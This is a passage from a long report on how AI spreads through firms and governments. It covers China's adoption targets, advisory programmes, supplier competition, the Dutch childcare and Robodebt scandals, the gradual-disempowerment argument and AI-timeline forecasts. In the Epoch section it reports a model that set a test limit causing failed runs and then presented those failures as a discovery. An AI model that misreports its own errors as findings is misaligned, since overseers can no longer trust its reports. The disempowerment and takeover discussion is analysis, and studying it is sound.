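The 70% and 90% targets refer to "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents", but the State Council does not define the unit, which might be people, devices, firms or industries. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese legal and policy experts, whether the targets cover the whole economy or only the six priority areas. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also found no guidance on how to measure penetration.

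The choice of unit matters as much here as it did for the insurance office with three different adoption rates. Counting devices could produce an especially high rate. If 90 of a factory's 100 workers have phones with an AI assistant, penetration is 90%, even if the factory uses AI only to translate emails.

Three official figures from late 2026 show the same problem:

- The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, puts AI penetration in "key industries" above 80%, Xinhua reports.
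- An official at the industry ministry put adoption among manufacturers "above the designated size" at more than 30%, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). That size is usually annual revenue of 20 million yuan, or about $3 million.
- China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by mid-2026, a penetration rate above 50%, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

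The last figure, 700 million users, is the easiest to interpret because it is about half of China's population. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) describes it as an estimate and uses the same word for penetration, *pujilü*, as the State Council's targets. But 76% of users said they ask chatbots questions, so the figure doesn't measure industrial adoption.

The 80% and 30% figures can both be true only if they measure different things. The 80% might be the share of industries with at least some AI, or it might leave out many ordinary manufacturers. The 30% is more useful for a forecast because it is a share of firms in a known group. It can't be compared directly with the American rate, which includes very small firms.

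If the planning agency's 80% counted towards the target, China would have passed its 2027 goal a year early, although Sheehan had called the targets "borderline impossible". Probably nobody intended the targets as precise measurements. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats them as signals to officials and firms about where to focus. She suggests judging the plan by output per worker in each industry, which would at least detect AI that firms have installed but barely use.

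### Advice for small firms

A small firm may have access to cheap AI but employ nobody who knows what to do with it. Farmers had the same problem with new seeds and fertilisers. In 1914 the United States created a national extension service, which sent advisers to farms to explain research from public colleges. Since the late 1980s the federal government has supported a similar network of centres for small manufacturers, now called the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

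In "Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth" (1999), the economist Ron Jarmin compared American plants that used such centres with plants that did not. Between 1987 and 1992, output per worker grew 3.4% to 16% more at the plants that got advice. He tried to correct for the possibility that ambitious managers are more likely to ask for help, but his estimates varied widely with the method he used.

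Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets advice. For "Does Management Matter?" (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to some of 17 Indian textile firms. The consultants introduced routines such as recording defects and tracking stocks, and productivity rose 17% in the first year. When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the comparison plants. The firms were few and fairly large, so the result may not apply to small businesses such as bakeries.

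Cost is the main obstacle to offering such help widely. An adviser who spends five weeks with each firm can serve about ten a year, so reaching 60,000 firms a year, only about 1% of American employers, would take 6,000 advisers. In an experiment with Colombian car-parts makers, Leonardo Iacovone, William Maloney and David McKenzie (2022) found that advising firms in small groups cost about a third as much as advising them individually. Group advice improved management by a similar amount and had clearer benefits for sales and employment.

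Automated advice is cheaper still but usually has smaller effects. A 2019 review in *Science* by Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined experiments that sent farming advice to phones in Africa and India. Yields rose by 4%, and the odds of using recommended products such as fertiliser rose by 22%. If 30% of farmers would have used these products anyway, about 34% would use them after receiving the messages.

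These studies support advising firms as a policy, but they mostly test simple practices with known benefits. An adviser who recommends AI must also judge whether the system works for that firm. The EU's digital innovation hubs have a sensible approach called "test before invest", which lets a firm try a system with expert help before buying it. The hubs also offer training, help finding finance, and introductions to partners, according to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*. Because the hubs can't help every applicant at once, the Commission could choose among similar firms by lottery and compare those chosen with the rest two years later. That would provide the causal estimate that all four national programmes lack.

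### Model suppliers, prices and the cost of switching

Public training and advice achieve little if firms can't afford AI or fear depending on one supplier. Price has become a much smaller obstacle since 2020, when GPT-3 cost $50 per million tokens on the plan described earlier. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of roughly matching the first ChatGPT model on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or by a factor of about 19 a year. The best models cost far more, and new systems often use many more tokens per task, so a firm's bill may still rise.

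Prices fell even though a few companies dominate the market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, exceeds 1,800. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, so these three companies alone already contributed 2,693 points. Concentration has hardly changed since, but OpenAI lost almost half its share within two years. This suggests real competition, although Menlo's survey of business buyers is not ideal evidence because Menlo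 has invested in one of the companies.

Open-weight models add to the competition. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, and customers can switch hosts for a better price without changing models. A hospital can also run the model itself and keep patient data on its own premises, though this may cost more unless it uses the model heavily.

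Chinese companies have released many of these models. The top six models on a global usage ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). A cheap model can attract a lot of use but little revenue, so this ranking is consistent with Menlo's figures. The business buyers Menlo surveyed used open-weight models for only 11% of their work with language models in 2025.

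Firms rarely switch AI suppliers. In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, 11% of the teams building AI products had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Market shares could still change quickly because new spending was growing fast.

For example, suppose an insurance office pays an AI supplier 25 cents for each of 100,000 claims a year. A rival offers the same service for 15 cents, which would save the office $10,000 a year. But switching would mean spending $30,000 to rewrite instructions and retest the results. The savings would take three years to cover that, and by then both prices will probably have changed. Staying is reasonable, but if the supplier raises its price or withdraws the model, the office will have to spend the $30,000 anyway.

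Standards can reduce this cost, much as Sellers's screw thread did for workshops. If each of 20 models needs its own connection to each of 50 business programs, developers must build 1,000 connections. With a common interface they need only 70, one for each model and one for each program. Anthropic published one such interface, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and other major suppliers adopted it, so governments don't always have to write the standard. But they can remove other obstacles, as the EU's Data Act does by requiring cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, banning charges for switching. Even with both measures, a firm must still test a new model on its own work.

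### Why AI use differs between countries

Countries with access to the same models use them to very different degrees. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, measured this for Anthropic's Claude with

usage index = country's share of Claude use / its share of working-age people

A value of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. In August 2025 the index was 7 for Israel, 4.57 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. A working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. The index covers a single American product that Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so it would miss people who prefer a local chatbot.

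Income explains much of the variation. Appel and colleagues found that 1% higher GDP per person went with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7). But income doesn't explain everything, since Israel has a lower GDP per person than Singapore and a higher index. The type of work matters too. More than half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that AI had spread less far beyond software developers in India.

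The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, but only 23% in low-income countries. Cheaper models don't help people who are offline, so electricity and mobile networks may do more for AI adoption in low-income countries than any AI programme.

Language also affects adoption, because models work less well in languages with little text to learn from. In "AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries" (2025), Microsoft researchers estimated that countries where such languages predominate have about 20% fewer AI users than their income, internet access and other conditions would suggest. This was a statistical comparison, so some other difference between the countries could be responsible. South Korea's experience is consistent with the result. Microsoft estimated that AI use there rose from about 26%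 to 31% of working-age people during 2025, and attributed this partly to better Korean-language performance, government policy and popular image tools.

Skills affect what people gain from AI as well as whether they use it. "The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance" reports an experiment in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random group of small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser brought no benefit on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask for help with harder problems and may have been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business. Free access would have raised adoption in both groups, but the struggling owners also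 needed someone to help them choose which advice to follow.

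## What happens when public bodies build AI into their decisions?

A parent who thinks a tax office's software has treated her benefit claim unfairly can't switch to another provider, as an insurance customer can. When a government automates a bad decision, the people affected depend on officials, courts and journalists to get it corrected.

### Forty-seven uses of prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that use machine learning predictions about a person's future to help decide how to treat them. They studied eight of these closely, four of which appear below. In each case, the system predicts a measurable stand-in for what its users want to know.

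| System | What users want to know | What the system predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US courts) | Risk of releasing a defendant | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (Pennsylvania) | Child maltreatment | Foster care or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate (colleges) | Risk of dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment until next autumn | Whether to offer help |
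| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical need | Health care costs | Whether to offer extra care |

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the same authors, most of the 47 systems use the decades-old methods mentioned earlier, mainly regression, and none use transformers, the design behind modern language models. Newer methods might not help much. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple model with two inputs was almost as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts, which no algorithm can predict from a defendant's records.

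The paper raises seven objections to such systems. One is that a correct prediction isn't enough to decide what to do. A college may correctly predict that two students will leave, but tutoring can help only the one who is failing, not the one moving to another city. Another is that the decision can change the outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. The data may also be a poor stand-in for what officials want to predict. Arrests, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Or the training data may come from places unlike the one where officials use the system. Some American courts use a risk tool built on data in which violent reoffending was more than ten times as common as it is locally, so the tool leads them to detain too many people.

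A further objection is that, mathematically, imperfect predictions cannot be equally accurate by every measure for two groups with different re-arrest rates. Suppose a court uses a model to predict re-arrest for 1,000 people in each group, and the police will re-arrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the people who will be re-arrested, and 70% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Its wrong flags fall on 150 of the 500 people in group A who will not be re-arrested (30%), but on only 60 of the 800 in group B (7.5%). As long as the re-arrest rates differ, only perfect predictions could equalise all three percentages.

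The last two objections are that people learn to game a score, and that a proper process for challenging it takes up much of the time the software saves. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers answer all seven objections. Their evidence justifies asking developers for proof, but it doesn't show that every system fails. They tested eight systems against each objection, and in 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or indirect evidence, partly because developers disclose so little. To replace a model that an agency abandons, they suggest simple eligibility categories or, for scarce benefits, a lottery among qualified applicants, though they concede that these have faults too.

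### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. In 2013 it began to score applications with a "risk classification model", which estimated how likely each one was to contain errors and adjusted itself using new cases. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it got higher risk scores.

An official then examined the high-scoring applications but could not see what had raised their scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The authority suspended these parents' benefits and asked for more evidence, often without telling them what was missing. It could demand that they repay a large sum at once over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them, which gave it a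 reason to keep looking.

Even a fairly accurate model flags many honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 benefit applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 1,600 fraudulent applications and 4,900 honest ones, so about three in four flagged applicants have done nothing wrong. A quick, polite check would do them little harm, but they could lose their homes if their benefits are suspended first.

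The authority wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. The public learned of the scandal in 2018, five years after the model's introduction. The government announced compensation and resigned in January 2021. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

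Amnesty describes the model as a small part of the Dutch scandal, which also involved harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored warnings. A summary of the paper by Wang and colleagues oversimplifies by attributing the 30,000 accusations to the algorithm. Civil servants changed the scoring from 2016 so that single parents, people on low incomes and foreign nationals got higher risk scores, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* Even with a perfectly fair model, parents would still have faced ruin over a missing signature because of the repayment rules.

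Nobody assessed the model's effect on people's rights before the authority used it, and neither parents nor the officials handling their cases could find out the reasons for a score. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. It divided each benefit recipient's yearly income in tax records by 26, assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight, and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight.

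A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If every extra dollar of income reduces her benefit by 40 cents (an invented rate), the government will demand 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, that she doesn't owe. As The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out, averaging suited people with steady jobs, but many people on benefits work irregular hours.

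Officials had used tax data before, but when the figures didn't match, they usually asked employers for pay records. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services left it to recipients to prove that the average was wrong. Debts could go back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and many people no longer had their payslips. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

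The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averages until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

Unlike the Dutch parents, Australians had a working right of appeal, and many won. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. Australia lacked a rule forcing the department to stop, or to get a court's opinion, once its own lawyers or a tribunal had found the method unlawful.

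Robodebt is relevant to AI because the department could have set up any system the same way. It removed the employees who used to check each case, made recipients disprove their debts, and applied one error to hundreds of thousands of people. A neural network might have estimated fortnightly pay more accurately, but the law required the actual figure, so debts based on its estimates would have been unlawful too.

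### A trial in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department wanted to spend less time on people who were unlikely to commit a serious crime, and used a machine-learning model to identify them. In an experiment, the department randomly assigned 1,559 of these people to either normal supervision or about half as many office visits. Over the following year, the two groups showed no significant difference in offending (Barnes and colleagues, "Low-Intensity Community Supervision for Low-Risk Offenders," 2010).

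The trial tested the effect of the decision as well as the accuracy of the forecast. If the model had picked the wrong people, or if frequent visits had been preventing crimes, the group with fewer visits should have offended more. The result means the department could supervise low-risk people with fewer officers and move the other officers to harder cases. It doesn't show that machine learning was necessary, because nobody compared the model with a simpler way of choosing low-risk people. The decision was also unusually safe to automate, because it only made supervision less burdensome for the people it affected.

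### Purchasing terms and impact assessments

Governments buy much of their AI, so a contract may determine whether anyone can test a system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, examined 13 purchases at four agencies. To save time, the federal emergency agency used an existing contract to buy software that helps communities plan for disasters, so it couldn't require the supplier to test the software after the purchase. It also bought a system that assesses storm damage, but had not secured the right to share its results with state governments.

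Federal guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to include contract terms on the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one supplier. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from its purchases, so each may repeat the others' mistakes. Careful purchasing is also slow. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a standard contract can take two years, by which time the product may be out of date.

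In an impact assessment, a public body works out whom a system could harm, and how, before launching it. In Canada, federal departments must answer a published questionnaire that places each automated decision system in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The EU's AI Act will require many public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights from December 2027. Such an assessment could have caught the Dutch model's use of nationality, which was visible in its design. It would have been less useful against Robodebt, because officials had already heard about the main problem and carried on.

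### What the US government reports in 2026

Public registers let outsiders see which AI systems a government uses, and the American one is among the most detailed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than a year earlier. Much of the increase reflects better reporting. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the growth. Its count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

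*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, by AI Analytics, counts only 1,040 of the listed federal AI uses as fully operational. The rest were mostly pilots, plans and retired systems. Everyday tools are largely missing from the list because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report off-the-shelf products in bulk. The inventory also leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. GAO reported in October that the Defense Department had 378 uses by February 2026.

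Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor these uses, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer a way to appeal. The table shows what agencies reported about four of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
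| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Human failsafe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Some of the 445 systems are not yet in use, but Brookings found that even among those that are, more than 85% lacked some of the required information on managing risks. A blank answer doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing. In April 2026 agencies had to meet the minimum standards for certain high-impact uses or switch the systems off. Around that time several agencies added detail to their entries, and some removed the high-impact label.

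Agencies can avoid the safeguards by saying that AI only informs an official's decision. Agencies first presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not, often for this reason. The Dutch model might have been exempted for the same reason, since an official looked at every flagged application. Inspectors continue to find gaps. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector for tax administration found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the tax agency's high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

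### Human review and the right to appeal

Having an official involved protects people only if the official notices the software's errors. For a time, a fault in the Allegheny child-welfare tool caused it to show staff some wrongly calculated risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

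"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail decisions, estimated that 90% of judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than chance in their overrides. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm.

The two results are compatible. Allegheny's staff had the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they could notice a badly wrong score. The judges were mostly second-guessing scores that the software had calculated correctly, and improving on those requires predicting better than the software does. Human review therefore seems more useful for catching faulty inputs than for improving sound predictions, and it works only if reviewers have information of their own. The Dutch officials, who saw a score without reasons, had little to compare it with.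 Ben Green (2022), a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable.

European law gives people some protection from decisions made by software alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So an agency can't avoid the rule merely by having a person approve each result.

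An appeal can correct errors that reviewers miss, but only if people know the reasons for a decision and can afford to challenge it. Robodebt shows that what happens after a successful appeal matters too. If 50 people win on the same ground, an agency should have to re-examine every case it decided the same way.

### Gradual disempowerment

Robodebt caused harm partly by removing staff who might have noticed absurd debts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern to whole societies. It argues that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that lets its workforce decline loses revenue.

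If AI took over this work, governments would have less reason to keep citizens educated, prosperous and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because each ministry or company could replace people to save money or keep up with rivals. Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, might also backfire by making citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, people would permanently lose control of their future and might not survive.

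The best reply is that governments answer to citizens for reasons other than their labour. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway built strong institutions before it found oil, and it remains a democracy despite earning a great deal from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that people can keep control of advanced AI as more and more jobs consist of supervising it, and that slow diffusion leaves time to adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress.

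These replies show that automation would not necessarily disempower people, but they don't settle what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone's work. Norway still needs its nurses, soldiers and tax officials, and today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

Much of the argument also depends on AI that is no longer narrow. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that automated specific tasks and let people move to more complex work.

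| Step in the argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Software replaces officials' judgement in routine cases | Narrow AI, or a simple rule like Robodebt's |
| The state monitors many more people with the same staff | Narrow AI, such as face recognition |
| Leaders rely on AI to draft and interpret laws | AI with broad knowledge and judgement |
| Police and armies no longer need people's cooperation | AI and robots that can do most of their work |
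| Most tax revenue comes from AI instead of people's work | AI that can replace people in most jobs |

Narrow AI is enough for the first two steps, which can do serious harm without the others. But in the Netherlands and Australia, courts, journalists and elected politicians still had the power to end the practice, though they took years to use it. The last step should be the easiest to notice in advance. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and that share would fall substantially if AI replaced most paid work.

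## Do the forecasts hold if AI does not stay narrow?

Forecasts for narrow AI could go wrong if more general systems replace it before most firms adopt it. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 on 4 January 2024, about three and a half years after it opened the API. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could already do nearly everything GPT-3 did, and do it better. A 2020 forecast of how industry would use GPT-3 in 2050 would have described a product that was withdrawn before most firms had tried any AI.

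### What leading models can do in December 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

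Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard.

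Leading models are therefore no longer narrow in the range of tasks they can do, but Epoch's results suggest that they still can't replace a person in most work.

### If progress stopped today

Acemoglu and Arnon estimated what would happen if firms gradually adopted AI of roughly GPT-4's ability and the technology did not improve. A forecast for 2050 also requires a guess about the AI of 2030 and 2040, which will arrive while firms are still adjusting to today's.

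A simple formula shows how much this matters:

share of work done by AI = A × B × C × D

Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do 50% of all work, that 40% of that work is worth automating, that the rules allow AI to do 80% of the work worth automating, and that firms have handed over 50% of the permitted work. AI then does 8% of all work. If AI became able to do everything and nothing else changed, its share would only double, to 16%. If better AI also made 80% of all work worth automating and led firms to hand over 90% of the permitted work, its share would reach 58%.

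The main disagreement is whether more capable AI also raises B, C and D, or whether those depend on people and institutions that change at their own speed.

### The argument that effects take decades anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor take the second view in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

An AI system may be capable of a task without being reliable at it. If a job has 100 steps and AI gets each right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Reaching that level takes practice, which can be slow where mistakes do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because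 developers could safely expand the driving only a little at a time.

Another reason is that organisations depend partly on knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced clerk at the insurance office may know which repair shops inflate their bills, but a model can't learn this from the claims manual. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to gather such knowledge sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share data slow this further.

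New knowledge can be even slower to obtain. Testing a drug or an economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run them. Finally, firms have to reorganise before they get the full benefit of AI, as factories had to with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into work that machines don't yet do, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking it.

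*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the argument that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so improving the system can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. The guide therefore says that readers who adopted its view because GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood it, and that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's mind either.

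This makes the argument consistent but hard to test. The argument also may not cover the whole period to 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. They also decline to give scenarios for years such as 2035 or 2045. Someone who accepts all their reasoning could still expect very rapid change in the 2040s.

Narayanan has since added a condition. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI that then improves itself still faster, arguing that it would leave the outside limits in place. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He still held that no laboratory achievement would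 suddenly put everyone out of work. In November's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they want more evidence on the prospects for self-improvement.

### The argument that general models remove the obstacles

The opposing case starts with the work of adapting AI to each task. Engineers had to build a separate vision system for each kind of inspection, whereas a general model needs only instructions and access to the firm's files. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this change has happened in translation. They object that real products still need a lot of ordinary software, such as the roughly one million lines in the systems that recommend social media posts. That objection is weaker now that models can write most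 of the code themselves.

General models can also help with their own installation. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to install and test software without help and to fix problems it sees on the screen. How much time this saves depends on what else the project involves. If a fraction f of a project lasting T months is technical work, and AI does that part s times as fast, the project takes

(1 − f) × T + f × T / s

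Suppose the insurance office needs 12 months to introduce its claims system. The technical work takes four months, and managers spend the other eight deciding which claims count as simple, negotiating with staff and setting up appeals. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the project still takes 8.4 months. AI can bring the total below eight months only if it also shortens the managers' work, for example by drafting the rules and testing them on old claims.

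In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the debate depends on whether AI will eventually match the full range of human abilities, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't. If a model lacks a skill, he says, a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. This is a good answer to part of the problem of unwritten knowledge, but recordings show what a clerk usually does and may contain few of the rare cases where her experience matters most. He also predicts where automation will end up without saying when. Even an AI that could do everything a doctor does would still need permission to prescribe.

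The most promising way around slow firms is to start new ones. New factories gained the most from electricity, but new firms take time to win customers. Suppose AI-based insurers start with 1% of the market and their share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. They would reach half the market in about 15 years at a growth rate of 0.3 a year, or in just under eight at 0.6, which means growing by about 80% a year at first. That is much faster than in most forecasts for 2050, but still far slower than the models improve.

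### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

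Their main reason was an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

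They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways, including these:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

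The dates are close together, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence, and a lot of it comes from one company. That evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR described much of it as open to several interpretations. Some public evidence points the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports fast progress in publicly available models and adds that their abilities are getting harder to measure. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

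The group's forecasts have changed a great deal within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. They later raised this to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their expectations had hardly changed. By November they believed that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. It is sensible to update on new evidence, but forecasts that moved this far in three months could also move back.

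These forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, not when hospitals, ports or tax offices will use it. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only moderately faster growth even in the survey's rapid scenario, but the AI in that scenario is less advanced than what the AI Futures Project now thinks may arrive before 2028. Karger and colleagues did not ask the economists about AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, so their answers can't settle how it would affect the economy.

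### Epoch's test of automated research

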